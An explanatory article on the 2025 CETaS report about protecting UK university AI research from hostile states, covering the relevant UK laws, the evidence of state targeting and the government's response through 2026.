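# "Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem": the 2025 CETaS report and its recommendations

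## What is the CETaS report, and what rules was it meant to improve?

*Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* is a report on how British universities can protect their artificial intelligence (AI) research from hostile states. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published it in March 2025. CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its mission is to inform UK security policy through research on emerging technology, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

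Megan Hughes, a research associate at the Turing, was the report's lead author. The co-authors came from Cardiff University's Security, Crime and Intelligence Innovation Institute. The report was out by 7 March, when Fay (2025) covered it in *UK's AI academics need to toughen defences against state actors*. Cardiff University's announcement, *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), followed on 17 April.

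The report makes 13 recommendations to government and academia. DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* repeats the claim that it is the first study of its kind to focus specifically on AI. The claim is narrow, since work on the general problem already existed. Dale Topley's *Why Trusted Research Matters Now* discusses case studies on state threats to UK universities that Coventry University had published the month before.

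It is less clear how Hughes and colleagues gathered their evidence. Cardiff University and the trade press describe the argument and many of the recommendations, but they don't mention a method, a sample or a list of interviewees. They also give no figure for the finding that awareness of security risks varies across the academic sector, so it appears to be a judgement by informed specialists, which may well be right, rather than a survey result.

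### What the report covers

"Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem" is about research at universities, most of which academics do in order to publish it. Protecting model weights at AI companies is a different problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model, so a company that wants to keep its model to itself has to protect that file for as long as the model is worth stealing. A university group usually wants to publish its methods, and often its code and data, within months, so the decisions that matter come before publication: whom to work with, whose money to take, what to share in drafts, and whether to leave some details out of the paper.

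Research security means protecting research, data and researchers from theft, covert transfer, interference or misuse, mainly by foreign states. The Russell Group (2024), which represents research-intensive universities, describes threats ranging from cyber-attacks on sensitive information to organisations that propose joint projects while hiding their links with foreign militaries. In Britain, research security is often called "Trusted Research", after the government's guidance.

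Dual-use technology is technology that people can use for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. In export control, the term refers more narrowly to goods, software and technology on an official list. The report uses it more loosely. Mark Say, in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, explains it as technology that people can repurpose for tasks its makers never intended. Much AI fits that description without appearing on any control list, which is one reason the legal rules cover less of the field than their penalties might suggest.

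### The law

Four bodies of law affected UK academics with foreign partners in early 2025. Each applies to a different activity: sending technology abroad, giving someone control over it, passing secrets to a foreign power, and bringing a foreign researcher into the laboratory.

**Export controls** apply to sending goods, software and technology abroad. The Export Control Joint Unit, which in 2025 sat in the Department for Business and Trade, administers licences for items on the UK's control lists. Under the UK government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, unlisted items may also need a licence if the sender knows or suspects that they will end up in a weapons programme, or if the destination is under sanctions. Sharing files through the cloud can count as an export. The guidance's list of high-risk fields includes telecommunications and information technology but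 does not name AI.

These controls exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, which together cover much academic work. Basic research means work done solely to add to knowledge, with no specific practical aim. Officials suggest two rough signs of it: a technology readiness level of about 1 to 3 (the low end of a standard scale of maturity), and a peer-reviewed article as the only intended output. Many AI papers would show the second sign but may not show the first, since a method that works on real data is often close to practical use. The basic research exemption does not apply where there are concerns about the end user or the destination, and the guidance warns that doctoral work on controlled technology will typically be too applied to qualify in full.

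The public-domain exemption begins only at publication, so a researcher needs an export licence to send a controlled, unpublished manuscript to an overseas journal for peer review. Officials stated this explicitly on 2 August 2024, as WorldECR (2024) reported. The rules do not depend on nationality, so explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside a British laboratory is not an export, provided that the technology stays in the country. Breaking the rules is a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison.

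**The National Security and Investment Act 2021** lets the government examine, attach conditions to, block or unwind an acquisition of control over a company or asset if the acquisition could harm national security. The Investment Security Unit, then part of the Cabinet Office, handles the cases. AI is one of 17 sensitive areas in which a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before acquiring a large enough stake in a "qualifying entity", such as a university spin-out company. A deal that goes ahead without this approval is void. Browne Jacobson's *National Security and Investment Act key points you need to know* lists the maximum penalties as five years in prison and a fine of £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

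Universities, however, deal mostly in intellectual property, and the duty to notify does not cover any assets, including source code, algorithms, databases and patents. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities gives the example of a foreign company that pays for a research project, sits on its steering board and takes all the resulting intellectual property. Neither party has to tell the government, but ministers can "call in" the arrangement for assessment if they reasonably suspect a risk. The university therefore has to decide whether to notify voluntarily. If it does, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. If it calls the deal in, it has another 30 working days to assess it, which it can extend by 45.

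**The National Security Act 2023** applies to espionage. Its three main spying offences came into force on 20 December 2023, and all of them require a link to a foreign power or a foreign intelligence service:

- obtaining or disclosing protected information, meaning information to which access is restricted for the safety or interests of the UK (maximum sentence: life);
- obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority (14 years);
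- assisting a foreign intelligence service (14 years).

Police and prosecutors enforce the Act, and no agency runs it in the way that the Export Control Joint Unit runs licensing. Every prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General or, in Northern Ireland, the Advocate General, according to the UK government's *New espionage offences* factsheet.

The trade secrets offence is the most important one for AI researchers to understand. A trade secret is information that specialists in the field do not generally know, that has commercial, industrial or economic value which would be damaged if it became widely known, and that someone could reasonably be expected to protect, whether or not anyone has. Unreleased code from a project with an industrial partner seems to meet this definition, while a result that researchers plan to post online next week seems to meet it barely or not at all.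 The government's example is a company employee who passes a secret about sensitive AI technology to the agent of a foreign power, which does little to clarify how the offence applies to ordinary university research.

The University of Cambridge's *Advice for working with partners outside the UK*, dated May 2024, tells staff that the Act creates no new duties for researchers but makes the consequences of mishandling information much more serious. Some foreign universities are under the direct control of their governments, so a routine collaboration can meet the foreign power test. Cambridge expects the vast majority of external contacts to fall outside the Act. It also tells staff that the individual has final responsibility for whether and how a collaboration proceeds.

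Part 4 of the same Act set up the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, a few months after the CETaS report. According to LSE's *Collaborative Research*, people must register political influence work that they do in the UK at the direction of a foreign power. They must also register a wider range of activities when ministers have specified the foreign power or entity involved. The scheme requires only disclosure, so a registered collaboration can carry on without approval.

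**The Academic Technology Approval Scheme** (ATAS) applies to people. Certain foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) before they begin postgraduate study or research in sensitive fields, according to the FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. The University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* describes these as fields in which knowledge could help a programme for advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction, so an AI project comes under the scheme only when its subject area does. Queen Mary University of London's *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* lists nationals of EU and EEA countries, Switzerland, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as exempt.

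ATAS has the most immediate sanction of the four. According to the University of York's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, a university cannot issue a certificate of sponsorship for a skilled worker visa until the ATAS certificate arrives, and a visiting researcher cannot start work without one. But the scheme covers only people who come to Britain, not a co-author who stays in Beijing or Tehran and works by video call.

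### The advice

Outside these laws, researchers have guidance, which Hughes and colleagues mainly wanted to improve. The recommendations that Cardiff University and the press describe concern advice, training, funding and publishing practice. They do not include a new criminal offence or licence.

Trusted Research is the government's guidance and outreach on safe international collaboration. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched it in 2019, according to the UK government's *Dedicated government team to protect researchers' work from hostile activity*. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of MI5 that advises on protection against state threats, has since replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. The NCSC advises on cyber security. Neither the NPSA nor the NCSC licenses research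 or punishes universities that don't follow its advice.

Under the guidance, academics should consider whether a project is sensitive, who owns the partner, whether the partner has military ties, and who will see the data before they sign anything. At LSE, researchers assess the academic risks, while the research office carries out due diligence by checking a partner's or funder's ownership, links and record, usually from public sources. The government leaves the decision with the university. In October 2026, a Foreign Office minister said in answer to a parliamentary question that universities "remain responsible for due diligence" on their international collaborations (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026).

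Academics can get help with hard cases from the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) through a contact assigned to their institution. According to DSIT's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), the government set up RCAT in 2021 and opened its advisory service in March 2022. RCAT advises on the national security risks of particular collaborations and on which regulations apply to them. It cannot make a university notify the government of a deal under the 2021 Act.

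In 2025 RCAT was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which the report addressed several of its recommendations. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. RCAT and the Investment Security Unit are now both in the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

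An academic who ignores Trusted Research or RCAT does not break the law by doing so, though what they do as a result might. However, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, requires the organisations it supports to adopt its own Trusted Research principles and to be able to show what controls they have in place. This obligation falls on the institution, so an individual researcher will probably encounter it as a form from the research office, between winning the grant and starting the work.

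Hughes and colleagues' central claim is that guidance exists but researchers have little reason to follow it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* explains that so many government departments are involved in research security that academics and support staff struggle to get a clear answer, which weakens any incentive to follow non-binding advice. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* adds that the pressure to publish also discourages compliance. Annie Benzie, of the Cardiff institute, spoke of "fragmentation" between the measures that government enforces and how clearly it tells academics what support they can get. Researchers who follow the guidance spend time on checks and may lose a partner or a grant, but they would often notice no difference if they skipped it.

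## Why does the report say university AI research is exposed to hostile states?

Hughes and colleagues think China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are especially likely to take advantage of skipped checks. Infosecurity Magazine lists these four states as the report's greatest threats to academic AI research. Hughes later led a second CETaS study on AI in the same countries and how they cooperate, which DIGIT covered in *How Worried Should We Be About Hostile State AI Collaboration?*

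### What a hostile state could take, and how

Some university AI groups work with sensitive datasets. Someone who obtained the data behind a model could learn things relevant to British defence planning or intelligence work, even if they had no use for the model. A state could also take the model and use it maliciously, or learn the method and build its own version.

ITPro gives the example of a tool designed to counter the misuse of AI. Suppose a university group has trained a program to recognise AI-generated fraud. An attacker who steals it can keep altering fakes until the copy no longer flags them, without the defenders noticing. The attacker would probably also get a fair idea of what similar tools miss. Research with a purely protective purpose can therefore be worth stealing. If the group published the tool, an attacker could do the same without stealing it.

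The routes differ mainly in how much the university cooperates, and a hacker needs only someone there to make a mistake. Loughborough University's *Case study* describes a junior researcher who received an email asking for comments on a conference poster. It appeared to come from a PhD student they had met on a training course, but the address differed from the student's by a few numbers. The attached PDF ran a script that opened all the researcher's OneDrive files to the sender, whom Loughborough describes as a state-sponsored hacker. Universities' openness makes such tricks easier. NCSC's *The cyber threat to universities* points out that an attacker can use a university's website to work out whom to target, how to reach them and what story they would believe.

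The report lists "duplicitous collaboration" alongside espionage and theft. In a joint project, the university itself gives the other party access. A partner sees drafts, code and early results that outsiders don't, and a funder may acquire rights over the results. An employer who recruits the researcher gets what that person knows, including unpublished failed attempts. Anyone can read what the group publishes.

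Only some of this is illegal. Reading a journal is legal, breaking into a OneDrive account is a crime, and a joint project may be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the partners share and what one of them has concealed.

### How academic life creates the openings

Academics are under pressure to publish their data and code with their results, and journals often reject papers without them. Other researchers need this material to check the work, but it also helps a military laboratory reproduce the work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these practices "embed an inherent vulnerability in academic culture".

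It is debatable how much a hostile state gains this way, since everyone else can read the paper too. Restricting publication also has drawbacks. *UK National Security Advantage from Disruptive Technologies* (Hüsch and Buckley, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, quotes one academic who thought the worry about espionage was overblown, because anything stolen from a British laboratory would be in print within a year anyway. This argument is a good one when the paper contains everything of value, but it is much weaker for confidential data, which researchers do not publish, and for work in which a year's lead matters.

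Researchers informally send each other drafts, unfinished code and ideas, often before anyone has signed an agreement. A research office usually makes its checks when it receives a contract or grant application, so it may never hear of these exchanges.

When a project does reach the research office, the checks can be slow because there are so many possible risks. According to Cardiff University, academics also have to do these checks without a clear view of current threats. More guidance does not necessarily help. When the government issued new advice on foreign interference, Wonkhe's *Jacqui Smith's secret service* described the guidance for universities as voluminous, complicated and overlapping. A researcher with a deadline therefore has a reason to go ahead without asking, which most benefits the partners with the most to hide.

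Even a careful researcher may not recognise the risk. Hughes and colleagues write that it is difficult "to foresee and quantify the risks stemming from early-stage research". Neil Ashdown, then a doctoral researcher at Royal Holloway, said in The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage* that beyond a small core of clearly sensitive subjects there is a growing grey area of projects that might have unforeseen effects, and that AI is "a prime example". Hüsch and Buckley add that intelligence officials may know a technology matters for defence but not tell the academics working on it, either because the information is classified or because the two groups have no regular way to talk.

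Universities that are short of money find it harder to refuse doubtful offers. Hüsch and Buckley report that spending per student in higher education has fallen by 18% in real terms since 2012, and that international students' fees rose from 5% of university income in the 1990s to 23% in 2023. These figures cover universities as a whole, so they indicate general financial pressure but reveal little about any AI group's budget. Hughes and colleagues also worry about people leaving for better-paid jobs at organisations that may have links to hostile states. Hüsch and Buckley found that British universities produce many highly qualified science and technology postgraduates, but that the country has too few top-level jobs that need their expertise.

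### Evidence that states target universities

Coventry University's *State threats and universities* (2025) is the closest thing to a public record of incidents. Its researchers asked staff at several British universities about actual and near-miss incidents involving state threats, including what happened, what the university did and what others could learn. Some incidents were technical and took IT specialists to detect. Others arose from informal collaborations, funding, geopolitics or risks to reputation, which matches much of the CETaS threat model. Topley summarises one case in which an overseas partner pressed a university to share controlled research data, and the university urgently reviewed its export control obligations to avoid an unlawful transfer.

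The case studies show that such incidents happen but not how often, because the researchers chose them for their lessons rather than drawing a sample. They are also about universities in general rather than AI.

MI5 has more information but publishes very little of it. In April 2024 its director general, Ken McCallum, joined the deputy prime minister and the interim head of the NCSC to brief the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group's 24 universities. The government named no foreign state in its announcement, but The Record reported that an internal review by the security services had concluded that countries such as China were using both "overt and covert mechanisms" to acquire intellectual property.

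In October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) reported a 35% rise over the previous year in the number of people under investigation for state threat activity. This is limited evidence of a growing threat to universities, although university administrators have quoted it as a reason to take research security seriously. The category includes espionage against universities, Parliament and critical infrastructure, as well as sabotage, arson and violence. McCallum gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 20 people to 27 or from 200 to 270. Some of it may reflect extra effort by MI5, which had expanded its work on Iran that year.

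In a less quoted but more relevant remark from the same speech, McCallum described "a steady stream of attempts to lure UK academic experts" as part of China's covert acquisition of technology. This is direct official support for the recruitment route, though he gave no number, named case or field of research. He linked Russia and Iran mainly to surveillance, sabotage and plots against people, and did not mention North Korea. MI5 issued a further alert in September 2026, but most of the public evidence about British universities still concerns China.

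Figures on cyber attacks are larger, but it is harder to tell who is behind the attacks. ITPro cites a Microsoft warning that almost half of UK higher education institutions were experiencing breaches or attacks every week. Criminals attack universities too, so the figure is better evidence of weak defences than of state espionage.

### Do academics and officials agree about the problem?

Hüsch and Buckley's study is the best independent check on what Hughes and colleagues say about incentives. They held anonymous, semi-structured interviews with 57 people: 30 from the public sector, 14 from academia, 10 from the private sector and three from think tanks or civil society. The government funded the work, and more than half of the interviewees came from the public sector, so officials' views may carry extra weight. The study also covered quantum technologies, space and telecommunications as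 well as AI.

Interviewees said that academics had little incentive to consider national security in pure research, and that universities found the National Security and Investment Act and export controls hard to put into practice. The study supports the CETaS diagnosis well on these points. Interviewees disagreed about the size of the threat. Several academics valued their work with Chinese and Russian scientists, and some thought its benefits outweighed the security arguments, whereas security officials considered such partnerships high-risk. But people on both sides wanted more attention to the security of early research, especially when it might have military uses.

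Ashdown returned to this disagreement in RUSI's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025), citing an analysis which found that only a minority of academics see research as under threat. The analysis interpreted this as a sign that officials exaggerate the danger, while Ashdown thinks it shows that the government has failed to get its warning across. The finding fits both interpretations, since academics who see no threat may be right or may not have heard about the incidents.

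### Open collaboration on AI and computing

The evidence most directly about AI concerns collaboration that is mostly lawful and public. Britain has co-authored more AI papers with Chinese researchers than any other country except the United States, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

UK-China Transparency's *'One Network, Two Systems'*, by Eugenio Benincasa, counts 34 formal partnerships between British and Chinese universities in cyber security, computer science and telecommunications, nearly as many as China has with all 27 EU countries together. Almost half date from 2020 or later. Thirteen involve universities in China's defence research system, including four institutions with clearance for top secret military research.

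The largest is a joint institution run by Queen Mary University of London and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. It has produced more than 9,600 dual-degree graduates and 465 co-authored computer science papers. Benincasa also examined more than 100 staff profiles at the Beijing university and nearly 80 at Beihang University, which also has defence links. The profiles repeatedly showed military funding, redacted project titles and ties to intelligence agencies. Many of the Beijing staff involved in the Queen Mary partnership also do defence research.

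Benincasa is concerned that China's system works differently from Britain's. Defence Matters' *One Network, Two Systems* explains the argument that a British university can work with a defence agency on one project and keep the rest of its research separate, while China's policy of "military-civil fusion" expects civilian institutions to contribute directly to national security. If so, a British academic can infer little about where a joint project's results will go from the project's purpose.

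This is good evidence of access, but it does not show that any particular result passed from a British laboratory into a weapon or a hacking operation. The count also does not separate AI from the rest of computer science. Benincasa's most useful finding for the CETaS diagnosis may be that information about defence work disappeared from some of the Chinese staff profiles while the research was under way. A British research office that relied on public sources could therefore do everything the guidance asks and still miss the connection.

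*Shared Labs, Shared Harm* (2025), a study by the consultancy Strategy Risks, examines AI research at two state-backed Chinese laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the two published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 with overseas co-authors. The study names Oxford and University College London among the universities, but the figure of 3,000 counts papers with co-authors from any overseas country, so it does not measure British involvement.

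The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, gives a British example in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), its release about a study it sponsored. UKRI put $13 million into CAMERA 2.0, a programme at the University of Bath that listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. The release describes the project's focus as gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Zhejiang Lab also works with six institutes of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The funding was for the Bath programme, and Strategy Risks sees a loophole in this arrangement because a Chinese laboratory that does not receive the grant can avoid the funder's checks and still learn from the joint work.

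The study also shows how hard it is to judge dual-use research. The Human Rights Foundation says AlphaTracker, which SAIRI developed with American universities, can continuously monitor individuals in crowds. NTD describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour that can also recognise identities and track objects. Both descriptions may be accurate. A biologist tracking mice in a cage would have had little reason to think of policing, which is the difficulty Hughes and colleagues describe. But even if AlphaTracker could be used to watch people, that does not establish that anyone has used it that way.

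Strider's *From innovation to weaponisation* gives a higher figure of more than 8,000 joint publications and collaborations since 2020 between people at British organisations and people at research institutes linked to the Chinese military. Strider sells intelligence about such risks, and its total covers all of science and engineering, from AI to hypersonic vehicles. Nearly 400 of the papers had co-authors from a Chinese military university under US sanctions, and those seem more worth checking for security risks than the full 8,000.

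### Coercion at Sheffield Hallam

The best-documented recent case of Chinese state pressure on a British university concerned human rights research and did not involve AI or theft. Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University, studied allegations of forced labour among Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China. The BBC's *China intimidated UK university to ditch human rights research, documents show* draws on internal papers that Murphy obtained from the university.

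China blocked access to the university's websites in August 2022, which hampered student recruitment. In April 2024 three security officers visited the university's office in China, questioned a local employee for two hours and made clear that the research should stop. In September 2024 the university told the Chinese security service that it would not publish the last part of the research, and relations "immediately" improved, according to an internal document. In early 2025 the university told Murphy not to continue.

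The university has since apologised and said that Murphy can resume the research. It denies that it made the decision because of commercial interests in China, and cites other reasons, including its failure to get professional indemnity insurance. At the time, a Hong Kong clothing supplier was suing the university for libel over one of the reports. According to The PIE News, the government referred the allegations to counter-terrorism police.

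The case supports part of the CETaS argument because a foreign state was willing to threaten a British university's staff and income. But the officers wanted to suppress research, whereas the AI threat model is mostly about hostile states acquiring it. More training in due diligence or tighter control of code would not have helped Murphy. The UK government's *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference* distinguishes covert, corrupt or coercive influence from ordinary international work, most of which it treats as legitimate and valuable.

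### How much harm has stolen AI research done?

There is very little public evidence of harm from AI research stolen from British universities. McCallum described attempts to lure academics but gave no example of stolen AI work or its consequences. The security officials Hüsch and Buckley interviewed warned of potential espionage and theft. Benincasa and Strategy Risks documented relationships that could transfer useful knowledge. The misused detection tool in the CETaS report is an example of what could happen. None of these sources identifies an AI system, dataset or method that a foreign state took from a British university and used to hurt someone.

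That gap is only weak evidence that the harm has not occurred. Ashdown notes that public reporting is limited because universities and government are both sensitive about incidents, and was surprised that the Sheffield Hallam case became public at all. Murphy's case came to light because the university had written down what happened and Murphy forced it to hand over the documents. Theft of code or data may leave no such record, and the research group may never find out because the thief takes only a copy.

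## What does the report ask of government, and what has government done since?

Hughes and colleagues mostly ask government for information and money. They want it to give universities clearer warnings about risky partners, real examples of hostile activity and more help with checks. By December 2026 the government had met some of these requests. MI5 had publicly named a Chinese research funder, and RCAT had worked with more than 155 institutions. But universities still had no dedicated security fund, and the government had apparently not published the national strategy it had promised.

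It is hard to tell how much the CETaS report influenced any of this. RCAT and Trusted Research already existed when it came out, and universities and MPs have since asked for many of the same things.

### Guidance on high-risk institutions

The report recommends that DSIT, with support from NPSA, issue regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk partners or funders. Universities currently work this out for themselves, as Ben Moore, speaking for them, explained at a June 2026 hearing for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). Staff use software and search the Chinese internet for signs that a person or organisation has military links. If they find any, they can ask RCAT or the security services what else is known and how to reduce the risk. Senior managers then weigh the scientific benefit against the dangers, often with advice from a China or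 international risk group.

An official list would save research offices from repeating each other's searches. It could also draw on intelligence that universities cannot see, which would help when a Chinese laboratory removes mentions of its defence work from its website. But institutions can change their names or work through subsidiaries, and a busy research office might treat any partner missing from the list as safe. The list would therefore need frequent updates.

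The government has generally preferred to judge cases individually. Moore told MPs that decisions depend on the particular activity and that there are no red lines around whole technologies such as AI. Ministers have been more specific about research subjects. Christopher Smith of UKRI said that talks with China led by Patrick Vallance had identified preferred areas for collaboration and areas to avoid. Although this helps academics choose a topic, it does not help research offices check particular laboratories.

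The same committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its final report, *China and the UK economy* (2026), on 2 November. In it, MPs complained that ministers had not turned their broad priorities for China into "clear policies and rules". They want the government to state which forms of economic engagement are off limits, which need safeguards and which are fully permitted. Their proposed "red zone" covers trade and investment in a few critical capabilities, so it would not by itself provide the list of risky research institutions that CETaS wants.

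### The MI5 alert of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 MI5 named the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), warning that research funded through it could assist Chinese espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert* (2026). *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder* (Jones, 2026) reports that more than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on projects the institute funded. That figure covers all subjects, so it does not show how many worked on AI. MI5 told universities to review their ties to the institute and warned that they risked prosecution if the work continued.

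The alert is the closest the government has come to what Hughes and colleagues asked for, because it gave research offices a name they could immediately search for in their grants and contracts. It also makes it harder to plead ignorance, since under the National Security Act 2023 a person can be guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their work might do so.

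The warning came late, however, for the academics already involved. Some had presumably been through their universities' checks, which suggests the checks either missed the connection or did not treat it as serious. Regular official guidance might have stopped some of the projects earlier, depending on when MI5 learned about the institute. MI5 may have had good reasons to wait, such as protecting a source.

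A single public alert falls short of regular guidance, and the government has not announced wider changes to the rules in response to it. When the Conservative MP Alicia Kearns asked whether the alert would lead to reform of ATAS, a Foreign Office minister replied on 26 October that there were "no current plans", according to UK Parliament records. That answer is reasonable on the narrow question of ATAS, because the scheme vets incoming students and researchers, whereas MI5's warning was about who paid for the work.

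### Declassified case studies

Hughes and colleagues also urged NPSA to declassify and publish cases where the authorities had intercepted or disrupted a threat. They wanted to address the doubts of academics who hear general warnings but never see an example.

Moore described the same problem to MPs 15 months after the CETaS report. When a senior academic who has brought millions of pounds into a university asks for "real-world examples of this going wrong", the university can offer only anonymised, hypothetical American cases. Universities had been asking the government for declassified examples for some time, and would have accepted anonymised ones, but Moore said they "still do not have those".

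Moore's account leaves out Coventry University's case studies of real British incidents, though these came from university staff rather than intelligence files and so cover only what universities noticed. Ashdown argues in a RUSI commentary that anonymised studies in specialist reports will not reach most academics, and that people ignore warnings without "powerful, immediate examples". If Ashdown is right, one detailed case with a named institution would be more useful than many anonymous ones. It would also be harder to publish, since it could embarrass the university and reveal how MI5 learned of the incident.

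### More money for the Research Collaboration Advice Team

The report asks for dedicated funding so that RCAT can grow and give academics more help with due diligence. In March 2026, DSIT reported that RCAT had 19 staff, including 13 advisers based in Birmingham, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London and Salford. Since opening its advisory service in March 2022, the team had worked with over 155 institutions and recorded more than 3,800 "engagements", which included managing over 500 cases.

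Spread evenly over four years, that is about six engagements a year and one case roughly every 15 months for each institution. Each of the 13 advisers would cover about 12 institutions and handle about 73 engagements and 10 cases a year. These rough averages assume that every institution was involved from the start and that the team was always the same size, so the current workload is probably heavier. DSIT does not define an engagement, which could be anything from a short call to a long meeting.

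Judging by these numbers, RCAT appears able to examine a few difficult partnerships at each university closely, but not to check every partnership. University staff raised most of the detailed cases, so RCAT mainly sees problems that someone has already spotted. It will rarely hear about informal exchanges, such as an academic sharing code with a friend in Shanghai. AI is one of the six research topics on which RCAT advises most, along with advanced materials, communications, synthetic biology, advanced robotics and quantum technology. DSIT does not give separate figures for each topic.

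DSIT also reports that universities have improved. RCAT surveyed institutions in 2023 and again in summer 2025, and the later survey showed more confidence and more formal policies. But the institutions rated themselves, and all those in the 2025 survey already worked with RCAT. A university may feel more confident because its checks have improved or because its staff have got used to the forms. The survey did not measure whether universities now turn down more of the partnerships they should.

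RCAT's resources seem to be growing. Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency told the Business and Trade Committee that spending and staff numbers were rising at RCAT, the Export Control Joint Unit and the Investment Security Unit. Dunning also said that huge programmes with the Chinese military, like those that once involved Manchester and Imperial, no longer happen. Moore thought RCAT was still "a bit stretched" because universities use it so much.

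Funding more RCAT advisers would not necessarily make government decisions faster, because RCAT gives advice and does not make those decisions. Moore gave the example of a research project, sponsored by large British companies, that relied on two Chinese PhD students who were apparently the only people able to do the work. The government took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the sponsor withdrew. Moore believed officials had been waiting for scarce scientific experts to become available.

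The committee's final report supports Moore's complaint. According to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026), it found that the research security system "lacks agility and speed", which forces cautious universities to give up potentially valuable collaborations. MPs recommended better resources for the whole system, partly to prevent sensitive technology from reaching China and partly to let universities pursue worthwhile Chinese links safely. This case for funding is broader than the CETaS report's, because slow decisions can stop harmless research as well as dangerous research.

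### Grants for research security, and the Canadian comparison

Hughes and colleagues want UKRI to offer grants for research security work. A university that pays to check its partners has less to spend on teaching and research. The country as a whole gets much of the benefit, which is a good argument for public funding.

Canada already has such a fund. Its 2022 federal budget provided Ca$125 million over five years, roughly £70 million, to help universities identify and reduce research security risks. Moore told MPs that Canadian universities had to spend this money on managing risk and international partnerships. They had gone from one person on the job to employing Mandarin-speaking specialists who could trace a partner's subsidiaries and their owners. Moore said something similar could be "transformative" in Britain and suggested about £100 million over three or four years.

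That would be £25 million to £33 million a year, around twice Canada's annual rate. If the government divided it equally among the 155 institutions RCAT has worked with, each would get between £160,000 and £215,000 a year, enough for a few specialist staff. Universities with large AI and engineering departments have far more to check than small arts institutions, so an equal split would probably waste money.

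Smith was less keen on copying Canada. The two countries differ in the number and size of their universities, and Smith called security an "absolute obligation" that universities should fund by setting priorities. Smith also warned that burdensome new regulation could slow a system that people already find too slow. Smith's point about priorities is fair for a wealthy university but less convincing for one that is cutting staff. Moore was speaking for the institutions that would receive the money, and the evidence from Canada covers what universities there bought with their funding, not whether they prevented more thefts.

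The British government has promised £3 million, 3% of what Moore proposed. The minister Jacqui Smith announced the figure in February 2026 when answering a question about hostile states and universities, and said the money would strengthen existing support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* concludes that the burden of managing cooperation with China still falls disproportionately on universities.

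The CETaS report also calls for uniform grant terms. Academics often have several funders, and different security conditions for each would add to the confusion that Hughes and colleagues describe. UKRI could standardise terms across its own grants fairly easily. Smith said UKRI already asks about security when researchers apply and can pick up problems at peer review or later in the project. Charities, companies and foreign funders set their own terms, and persuading them to adopt common wording would take longer.

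### A classified map of AI research

TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* lists a classified map of AI research in higher education among the recommendations. Officials may know that a technology matters for defence without knowing which universities are working on it. The map would let them warn the right research group before it signed a contract or published its code. It would need to be secret because a list of the country's most sensitive AI projects would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

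Because the map would be secret, academics could not look up their own work in it, and it would help them only if someone with access contacted them. The public might also never learn whether the government had made the map.

Keeping the map accurate would also be difficult. Smith told MPs that the hardest thing for an institution is to know "who is talking to whom" when an idea is at an early stage. A map based on grants and published papers would miss those conversations. Dunning had a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. Dunning said such papers are "very easy to find", so a team could begin the map from public sources, but papers appear only after the collaboration has happened.

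### Briefings for publishers

Hughes and colleagues want NPSA and the NCSC to brief senior people at British publishing houses, academic journals and other research bodies, and to help them develop policies. Editors who require code and data would at least learn from a briefing which kinds of material to worry about.

The best-known recent briefing was for a different audience, university vice-chancellors. RUSI reported that MI5 called together more than 70 of them in early February 2026 to warn them about attempted intimidation and censorship by hostile states, compared with the 24 university heads invited in 2024. But vice-chancellors do not decide what journals ask their authors to publish, and many of the journals that matter to British AI researchers have editors abroad.

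### AI skills and talent

The report also asks the government to address the shortage of AI skills and to keep domestic talent from leaving academia for better-paid jobs.

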